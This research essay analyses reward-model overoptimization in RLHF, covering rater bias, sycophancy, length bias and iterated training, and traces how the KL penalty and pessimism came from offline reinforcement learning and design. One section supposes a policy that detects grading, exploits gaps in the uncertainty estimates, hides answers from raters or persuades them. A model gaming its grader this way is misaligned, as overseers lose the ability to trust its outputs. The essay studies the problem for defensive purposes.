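Repeating a noisy laboratory measurement usually brings the average closer to the truth, but adding more human judges may not, because they can all be wrong in the same direction. Laboratory tests sometimes have systematic errors too, as when a drug works in a dish but fails in patients. Such errors matter more in RLHF because developers often use human approval to measure qualities they have no other way to check.

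Leave out the prompt, and let b(x) = h(x) − f(x) be the amount by which raters overrate an answer. The comparisons carry information about the raters' judgment h, so pessimism guarantees that h(x̂) ≥ h(x) − 2u(x). Substituting h = f + b gives

f(x̂) ≥ f(x) − 2u(x) − (b(x̂) − b(x))

More comparisons from the same raters reduce u but not the last term. Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward. Under this assumption, whatever raters consistently prefer has a higher true reward.

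*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes one such bias, a preference for answers that agree with a user's false belief. Suppose π₀ agrees half the time and raters choose the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons. A perfectly fitted reward model then scores the agreeing answer 0.41 points higher. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 agrees 60 percent of the time, but with β = 0.1 it agrees 98 percent of the time. The reward model predicts the raters' choices correctly, and with plenty of comparisons an uncertainty penalty would be close to zero.

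Shapira and colleagues prove that optimization makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(f̂/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can therefore make agreement more common under strong optimization, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. The change in the rate of agreement is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the initial rate, so a policy that almost never agrees at the start changes little. In their experiments, reward gaps in favor of agreement were common.

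A reward model trained on human ratings can fail differently from a proof checker or a software test. A checker that rewards wrong answers has a faulty specification, whereas a reward model that favors agreement with the user may be accurately reproducing its raters' preferences. Hiring more raters may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and that checking whether they agree with one another will not remove it.

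This difference does change the remedy. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. They choose the penalty to keep the policy as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF policy without letting sycophancy rise. This requires someone to know about the bias and be able to recognize it in an answer. Limiting how far the policy moves from π₀ doesn't require that knowledge. For example, a quantilizer's bound applies to any harm that the score leaves out, whether the reward model or the raters missed it.

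### When longer answers win

A preference for long answers can come from the raters or from the reward model. Let ℓ be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and let the answer's true value be f = 4ℓ − ℓ², which is highest at 200 words. The initial policy produces 100-word answers, and no answer can exceed 600 words.

Suppose first that raters add two points per hundred words, so that h = 6ℓ − ℓ², and that the reward model learns h exactly. The search settles on 300 words. A design researcher who took the raters' approval as the objective would call this a complete success. For a developer who wants good answers, it is overoptimization, because the true value rose from 3 to 4 and then fell back to 3.

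Now suppose that raters judge correctly, but the comparisons cover only answers of 50 to 150 words. Longer answers really are better within that range, and the reward model fits the line f̂ = 2ℓ + 1, where ℓ is length in hundreds of words. The line is off by at most 0.25 in that range, but the search goes to 600 words, where the true value is −12. This is ordinary exploitation of a surrogate, and a lower bound helps. The actual error is (ℓ − 1)². If we cautiously estimate the error at twice that and subtract it from f̂, the resulting lower bound is highest at 150 words.

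| | Raters overvalue length | Reward model extrapolates wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Length chosen by score | 300 words | 600 words |
| Predicted value | 9 | 13 |
| True value | 3 | −12 |
| Length chosen by lower bound | 300 words | 150 words |
| True value with lower bound | 3 | 3.75 |
| Effect of new labels from the same raters | None | Correct the error |

Gao and colleagues give the reward model's wrong extrapolation about answer length as an example of extremal Goodhart. Their optimized policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

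Real reward models show signs of both faults. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and had people and models choose between the versions. Averaged over five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4 percent of pairs. For list formatting, reward models' choices differed from people's only about 15 percent of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators had picked the answer with list formatting in 65.5 percent of the pairs where only one answer had it, so the reward models' preference for lists seems to come largely from people.

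The disagreement over technical jargon looks more like wrong generalization. The annotators who labeled the training data favored jargon only slightly, at 54.4 percent, yet the reward models disagreed with people in the experiment on more than half of the jargon pairs. Length fell between lists and jargon. The annotators and the people in the experiment were different groups, so part of the disagreement may be between them. Training on additional pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced the models' average disagreement from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

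It is hard to tell whether raters overvalue length. In 99.3 percent of the comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two generated answers was also the one designed to be better. The researchers had annotators judge the same pairs again with the lengths reversed, but still could not separate a bias toward length from real quality, since a longer answer may contain more useful analysis. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences should be independent of length.

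A correction can therefore remove a legitimate preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods that weakened the link between reward and length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. It also argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimization toward other features that correlate with quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids the problem of removing a legitimate preference by using math questions, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. The goal is a reward model that does not prefer a wrong answer solely because of its length.

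### One tested design or every answer

*Design-Bench* scores the best of 128 candidates because a laboratory can test its candidates and use only the best, whereas a chatbot's users receive every answer it gives. Suppose an erratic method produces outputs worth 10 a tenth of the time and worthless outputs otherwise, while a steady method always produces outputs worth 5. A laboratory that tests 128 designs from the erratic method will almost certainly find one worth 10. A chatbot using that method would give answers worth 1 on average, so its developer should choose the steady method.

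If the policy itself is considered the design, developers can test it before release, but only on a sample of its answers. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a review of 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of finding none. At a million answers a day, that policy would still produce about 100 harmful ones. Liu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the average value J(π).

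Conservative methods remain suitable, but the developer should generally be more cautious than a laboratory, which loses only one test when a design fails. The form of caution may also change. Overestimates and underestimates of reward partly cancel across many answers, so the developer can use a method such as AdvPO to judge a policy by the uncertainty of its average reward. That is reasonable for everyday helpfulness, but where a single answer could do serious damage, the developer needs a limit that applies to each answer.

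### A starting point that already works

RLHF starts from a policy that already writes mostly fluent and relevant text, whereas gradient ascent on a robot's body parameters starts with no model of which bodies can walk. Uehara and colleagues explain why having such a policy helps. If invalid designs have a true reward of zero, an optimizer using the true objective will avoid them without an added constraint. An optimizer using a learned objective needs the constraint, because the learned objective may score an invalid design highly. The KL penalty provides this constraint because it is infinite for any policy that produces something the starting policy π₀ cannot.

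Design researchers use similar remedies in methods such as CbAS and BRAID. Kim and colleagues describe a sampler that draws each design x with probability proportional to p₀(x) · R(x), where p₀ is a pretrained model and R is a reward. If R = e^(f̂/β), this is the formula for the optimal RLHF policy under a KL penalty.

Uncertainty estimates are still needed even with a good starting point, because a fluent answer can be unlike any that raters have judged. Conversely, Uehara and colleagues accept that an uncertainty penalty can partly replace the KL penalty if all the measured designs lie within the pretrained model's range. This is often roughly true of RLHF, where language models write the answers that raters compare. A reliable uncertainty estimate would then discourage gibberish as well as unfamiliar claims.

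### Collecting new comparisons

In active learning, a learner repeatedly chooses new cases to measure. Kim and colleagues call offline optimization a "zero-round" version of this. RLHF, by contrast, can have as many rounds as the developer will pay for, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the Llama series among the systems trained in repeated rounds.

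Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting a run into rounds raises the final gold score. The gain comes entirely from the β_RL term, so new rounds would not reduce the regressional losses that Gao and colleagues associate with α_RL. They left the experiment to others, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran it in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters for four rounds, collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million parameters.

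The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. Past about 200 nats, gold scores were negative for the first-round policy but stayed positive for fourth-round policies. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after four.

The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from its supervised version. By the fourth round, the reward model had four times as much data as the original, which accounts for part of its advantage. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, so it matters which policy's answers the labels cover. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had overoptimized did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

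All of Wolf and colleagues' labels agreed with the gold model, so the experiment shows that new labels correct a reward model's errors in predicting its raters' judgments, but gives no evidence that they correct mistakes in those judgments.

Retraining can also reinforce errors, according to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns from, but standard training ignores this effect. In a simplified version with numerical rewards, accounting for it adds a term to each answer's score:

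−(f̂(x) − f(x)) · ‖∇f̂(x)‖²

The gradient here is with respect to the reward model's parameters. An overrated answer gets less weight because labeling it will lower its score in the next round. Since f is unknown, Gauthier and colleagues estimate the term from how the answer's score changed when the reward model was last updated.

In a test on a ten-dimensional design problem whose true objective had one narrow peak, standard iterated training first approached the peak and then drifted away, although the reward model kept receiving accurate labels. The corrected method, given the true values, reached the peak. Drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective. Without the correction, larger reward models did much better than smaller ones.

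The team also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model and had another model compare its answers to 817 questions. The corrected version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. When it could use the true preferences to select answers, it won 440 and lost 256. These results show that the correction helps, but they don't show that ordinary iterated training collapsed. The team trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limits its capacity and may make the problem look worse than it would be in larger systems.

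Being able to collect new labels changes the remedy more than having a good starting point does. An offline optimizer should avoid answers with uncertain scores, but a developer who is about to collect comparisons learns most from those answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* criticizes standard practice for relying on the policy's randomness to find such answers. Pessimism is still useful within a round, while the reward model is frozen, and for the policy released after the last round. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend that designers use online search to gather informative data and offline optimization to make the final choice. Laboratories can also run several rounds, so the ability to collect new labels separates RLHF from offline design but not from design in general.

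### A policy that manipulates its grader

Gradient ascent in protein design follows the surrogate's slope and has no representation of the surrogate or the laboratory, whereas a capable language model might detect that its answers are being graded and write them to mislead the grader. Gao and colleagues suggest that such manipulation might come with abrupt changes that break the trends they measured.

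The mathematics of pessimism still applies when a policy chooses an answer in order to deceive, provided the error bound u holds for every answer. In practice, developers can check uncertainty estimates only on the answers they have, and a policy that understands its grader could look for answers where the estimate is too small. Bukharin and colleagues' experiment suggests how much a deliberate search could add, since their adversarial policy found the reward model's errors far more often than ordinary overoptimization did. The researchers gave that policy its goal, so the result doesn't show how likely a policy is to attempt such a search on its own.

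A policy could also affect the labels, either by avoiding certain answers during training so that raters never see them, or by learning to persuade raters. Gauthier and colleagues' correction assumes accurate labels. If the labels are accurate, a policy that anticipates retraining stops giving overrated answers. If they come from biased raters, h replaces f in the added term, and the policy gets a bonus for answers that raters value more than the current reward model does, including answers that the raters overrate.

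Evidence that models do this on purpose is much weaker than the evidence for ordinary overoptimization. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that a model's outputs can pass an unwanted bias into its preference data and that RLHF then amplifies the bias, but the researchers had built the bias into the model.

If a policy manipulated its grader, a stronger uncertainty penalty would not be enough, because the policy could distort the data the developer uses to estimate uncertainty. The developer would also need comparisons of answers from other models, and tests that the policy cannot distinguish from ordinary use. A protein designer needs neither precaution, since a protein sequence cannot change its behavior in response to being measured.

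## Whether RLHF research drew on the earlier fields

Two fields can share a method because one borrowed it from the other, because both took it from a third field, or because similar problems led to similar solutions. The papers contain some evidence for telling these cases apart.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of borrowing is a statement in an RLHF paper that its method follows an earlier one. A citation next to a formula is nearly as good. Shared authors show that somebody knew both lines of work, but not that one led to the other. A similar formula or name is the weakest evidence, because many of these ideas are older than either field.

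Researchers who don't cite earlier work may still have known it and considered it irrelevant, or picked up an idea from it in conversation. For example, Gao and colleagues list Decision Transformers among the forms of optimization that deserve study. Decision Transformers come from offline reinforcement learning, so the team knew something of that field, yet they cite no work on it. Citations can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues at one point credit the inversion network to Brookes and colleagues, although Kumar and Levine invented it.

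Dates matter too. Most conservative methods for offline problems appeared between 2019 and 2021, so a paper from 2017 could not have cited them.

### The first papers on learning from preferences

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* cites nothing on offline reinforcement learning, learned dynamics or adversarial examples. It credits its basic approach to earlier research on reinforcement learning from preferences by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and its way of asking for comparisons to Aaron Wilson and colleagues. Its account of exploitation, in which an agent trained on a fixed reward model behaves strangely, draws on alignment research. There it cites *Concrete problems in AI safety*, a 2016 work that two of its authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had helped to write.

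The paper's one link to design is that it cites several systems in which a person's preferences guide a search for designs, including a 2010 method for animation that uses Bayesian optimization. These systems belong to online design and do not face the offline problem, because the person keeps answering questions during the search.

The 2017 method also used an ensemble. It trained three reward models, averaged their scores, and showed people the pairs of clips on which the three disagreed most. A human answer is more useful when the models put the chance that one clip beats another at 20, 50 and 90 percent than when all three put it at 60 percent. The method used disagreement only to choose questions, whereas later conservative methods used it to lower scores. Choosing questions this way made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it in 2018 after finding that it did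 no better than choosing at random and slowed training. Researchers did not test ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models until five years later.

Ibarz and colleagues made the first connection to adversarial robustness when they compared the relabeling of exploits to adversarial training, citing Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper. But the 2017 team had already relied on fresh labels to counter exploits, so the comparison explained an existing method rather than inspiring it.

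### Where the KL penalty came from

The clearest example of RLHF borrowing from the earlier fields is its standard safeguard, the KL penalty. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried to improve a chatbot using only recorded conversations. "Batch" is an older name for offline reinforcement learning. People had talked to more than 40 dialogue models over several months, and the team computed rewards from the people's reactions, such as how positive their replies were and how long they kept talking.

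The chatbot learned a function Q that predicted future reward for each possible next word, out of 20,000. As in other offline methods, these predictions were often too high for words that the recordings hardly covered. Jaques and colleagues therefore penalized the policy π for moving away from a language model p trained on ordinary text:

maximize E_π[r]/c − KL(π ‖ p)

Multiplying by c gives E_π[r] − c · KL(π ‖ p). This is the RLHF objective, with c in place of β and p in place of π₀.

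Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI wrote two months later that they were following Jaques's 2017 and 2019 papers in using a KL constraint. Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, credited the penalty to the 2019 paper alone. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep their chatbot near behavior that the data were likely to contain and to stop it from repeating a few stock replies, and Stiennon and colleagues give the same two reasons for the penalty.

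The penalty guards against a different error in each setting. Jaques and colleagues computed their rewards from recorded reactions, and the error lay in predicting future reward. In RLHF, the error lies in the reward model's score for a new answer.

The penalty could also have come from outside offline reinforcement learning. Penalties of this kind come from control theory and predate the 2019 paper. Jaques's 2017 paper, *Sequence Tutor*, had already used one to fine-tune sequence-generating models with rewards based on music theory. Ziegler and colleagues also had a separate reason to use the penalty, because it kept the text coherent and on topic in their experiments on writing style, where labelers judged only the style. OpenAI might have adopted the penalty even if nobody had applied it to offline data.

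OpenAI did not adopt two other ideas from the same paper. One was a lower bound on Q. The network predicted Q several times for the same word, each time with a different random set of its units switched off (a technique called dropout), and training used the lowest prediction. Like the worst-case rule for ensembles, this penalized words whose predictions varied widely. Jaques and colleagues called the resulting algorithm "pessimistic in the face of uncertainty". Neither OpenAI paper applied such a bound to its reward model.

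The other idea Jaques and colleagues proposed was to measure the penalty's distance from a weighted average of the models that had produced their data, for instance weighting each model by its share of the data. Because their recordings came from many models, they faced from the start the problem that Eisenstein and colleagues raised in 2023, that the initial policy may not have produced the data. Standard RLHF still measures the distance from the initial policy alone.

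Even then, citations went in both directions. Jaques and colleagues cite *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* and argue that asking people for explicit feedback does not scale, so they used people's reactions instead.

### Reward "delusions" in robots

Stiennon and colleagues report that heavy optimization made their summaries worse, and note that learned reward functions in robotics had shown similar behavior. For this they cite a second paper on offline reinforcement learning, *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019).

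That team, at DeepMind, trained a robot arm to lift and stack objects. Annotators watched recordings and drew curves showing how close the robot seemed to completing the task, labeling hundreds of frames a minute. A reward model fitted to these curves then scored all the robot's recordings, and a policy was trained on the scored recordings without running on the robot. Early reward models gave high scores to some undesired behavior, and the policies often exploited these "delusions". Annotators then labeled episodes that showed the delusion, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. Two or three rounds were typically enough.

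The citation is good evidence that OpenAI knew by 2020 that policies exploit learned rewards in offline robot training, but not that it borrowed a remedy from that work. Cabi and colleagues made no special correction for offline data and relied on new labels, as the Atari researchers had. Any influence may have gone from games to robots, since Ibarz and colleagues, several of whom also worked at DeepMind, thanked Serkan Cabi for feedback on their paper a year earlier. Stiennon and colleagues also compared their result with the overoptimization of ROUGE, the word-overlap score, citing research on summarization, so they knew of the failure from at least two other fields.

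### The references of the 2022 measurements

Conservative Q-learning, MOPO and conservative objective models had all been public for at least a year when Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in 2022. Their paper cites none of them and no other work on offline design, offline reinforcement learning or learned dynamics. It does cite Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers, several theoretical models of Goodhart's law, studies of overfitting in reinforcement learning, and about ten papers on adversarial attacks and defenses. Gao and colleagues call adversarial robustness a very closely related field.

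This omission is more informative than the gaps in the 2017 list, because the earlier work existed by then. But the paper's aim could explain it. The paper measures a failure without proposing a remedy, and it leaves the search for more robust reward models to future work, so it had less reason to survey remedies from robotics.

The list also shows how later papers can omit earlier work they draw on. Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty but do not cite Jaques and colleagues. They cite Stiennon and colleagues, who do cite Jaques and colleagues, and a 2022 paper that interprets the penalty as Bayesian inference. A reader who started with Gao and colleagues' paper would not learn from it that the KL penalty, RLHF's main safeguard, had been a method for offline data.

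The word "overoptimization" is weak evidence of a connection. Kurutach and colleagues used "policy overoptimization" in 2018 to describe a policy exploiting a learned dynamics model. Their method extends TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose lead author, John Schulman, also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so he could easily have seen the earlier phrase. But the term is a natural one for too much optimization, and Stiennon and colleagues had already used it at OpenAI in 2020.

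### Pessimism in RLHF after 2022

Coste and colleagues returned to using ensembles in 2023 and described their work as the first study of whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models. They credit their uncertainty-weighted rule to three papers from 2019 to 2021. One of these appears to be MOPO, which also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. If so, the rule came to RLHF from work that belongs to both offline reinforcement learning and research on learned dynamics.

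Coste and colleagues credit their worst-case rule to two optimization textbooks, which they also cite for taking the mean. The nearest earlier uses were in offline work. Jaques and colleagues took the minimum over dropout predictions in 2019, and Trabucco and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the minimum of an ensemble in 2021. Taking a minimum is simple enough that independent reinvention is plausible.

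The earlier results would still have been useful. Trabucco and colleagues' scores on the Ant task were evidence that an ensemble can leave much of the exploitation in place, two years before Eisenstein and colleagues found reward models with shared errors. Designing a robot's body is very different from generating a chatbot's answer, so this evidence would have justified testing for the same problem in RLHF, but not firmly predicting it.

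Theoretical work on RLHF openly borrowed the principle of pessimism from offline reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues used the principle and recommended conservative Q-learning, an offline method, as a practical approximation to their algorithm. Zhaoran Wang co-wrote both Liu and colleagues' paper on the imitation term for DPO and Jin and colleagues' proof that pessimism is efficient in offline reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues say offline reinforcement learning inspired BSPO, which restricts a policy to tokens that the data support.

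Some researchers also worked on both RLHF and the earlier fields. Chelsea Finn co-wrote both MOPO and Rafailov and colleagues' study of overoptimization in DPO. Lambert and Calandra described objective mismatch in learned dynamics in 2020 and explicitly applied the idea to RLHF in 2023.

### Offline design and alignment

Design researchers at first paid little attention to alignment research, just as alignment researchers paid little attention to design. The COMs paper's long reference list includes no work on alignment, although *Concrete problems in AI safety* was five years old and OpenAI had published its summarization results. Trabucco and colleagues write of designs that "fool" the model and of overestimated values. They credit their method to conservative Q-learning and compare it to adversarial training, citing the same 2014 paper that Ibarz and colleagues cite. That paper may therefore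 explain part of the resemblance between COMs and RLHF's practice of relabeling exploits.

BRAID (2024) is the first clear link between design and RLHF, through its co-author Sergey Levine, who also co-wrote COMs, MOPO and conservative Q-learning. BRAID adds an uncertainty penalty to RLHF's KL-penalized fine-tuning, so at least some of the borrowing went from RLHF to design.

A year later, in their review of offline design, Kim and colleagues borrowed the term "reward hacking" from *Defining and characterizing reward hacking*, a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues. They renamed it "objective hacking" to match their field's use of "objective". Gao and colleagues cite the same paper, and David Krueger co-wrote both it and Coste and colleagues' study of ensembles. Designers had for years described the same problem as overestimation or distribution shift, so the new name changed how they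 described it more than what they knew about it.

The review also lists language model alignment and AI safety among five directions for future research on offline design, alongside better benchmarks and uncertainty estimates, and its abstract mentions the safe control of superintelligent systems. One of its authors is Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now works on AI safety. The proposal suggests that some design researchers think their methods would help with alignment, but it doesn't show that anyone training chatbots has used them.

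### How strong each connection is

The table lists the main ideas that appear both in RLHF and in an earlier field. Its last column gives the evidence that the RLHF version came from the earlier field.

| Idea | Earlier form | Form in RLHF | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near a pretrained model | KL control for offline dialogue, 2019 | KL penalty, 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues state that they followed it |
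| Subtract a penalty for uncertainty | MOPO, 2020 | Uncertainty-weighted ensemble, 2023 | Citation, apparently to MOPO |
| Use the lowest of several estimates | Dropout minimum, 2019; ensemble minimum, 2021 | Worst-case ensemble, 2023 | Same formula, credited to textbooks |
| Choose by a lower bound on value | Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning, 2020 | Zhu and colleagues, 2023; Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Named method; shared author |
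| Use only actions the data support | Offline reinforcement learning | BSPO, 2025 | Stated inspiration |
| Separate a model's accuracy from its usefulness | Objective mismatch, 2020 | *The Alignment Ceiling*, 2023 | Same authors, stated |
| Label the inputs that fool the model | Adversarial training, 2014 | Relabeling of exploits, 2017 | Comparison made afterward, in 2018 |
| Reweight old data toward the optimizer's outputs | Retrained surrogates, 2020 | Ackermann and colleagues, 2025 | Similar formula only |

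The evidence of influence on RLHF is strongest for offline reinforcement learning. Its influence began in 2019, earlier than a search for the word "pessimism" would suggest, and reached the standard training recipe. RLHF research adopted the KL penalty at once but took up the lower bound only four years later. The papers don't explain the delay, but the KL penalty may have spread faster because it needs only a copy of the initial policy, whereas a lower bound needs an estimate of uncertainty, which is harder to obtain for a large reward model.

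Research on learned dynamics influenced RLHF later, mostly through individual researchers. Lambert and Calandra's work certainly influenced it, and MOPO's penalty probably did. There is no sign that older results on exploited simulations, such as those of Ha and Schmidhuber or Kurutach and colleagues, shaped the early RLHF experiments. A reward model does not predict states, so RLHF researchers had little reason to consult those results.

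Alignment researchers acknowledged adversarial robustness early and frequently, but for years they used it mainly as a comparison. Deliberate attacks on reward models, such as those by Bukharin and colleagues in 2025, use its methods more directly.

Offline design has the weakest claim to have influenced RLHF research. Of the three early RLHF papers that cite no offline design work, only Gao and colleagues' appeared late enough for the omission to mean much, and one reference list is weak evidence about a whole field. A shared source explains the resemblance better than direct borrowing does. COMs adapted conservative Q-learning to design, and RLHF theorists adapted pessimism from the same body of offline reinforcement learning research, so both groups could have developed similar methods without reading each other's papers.
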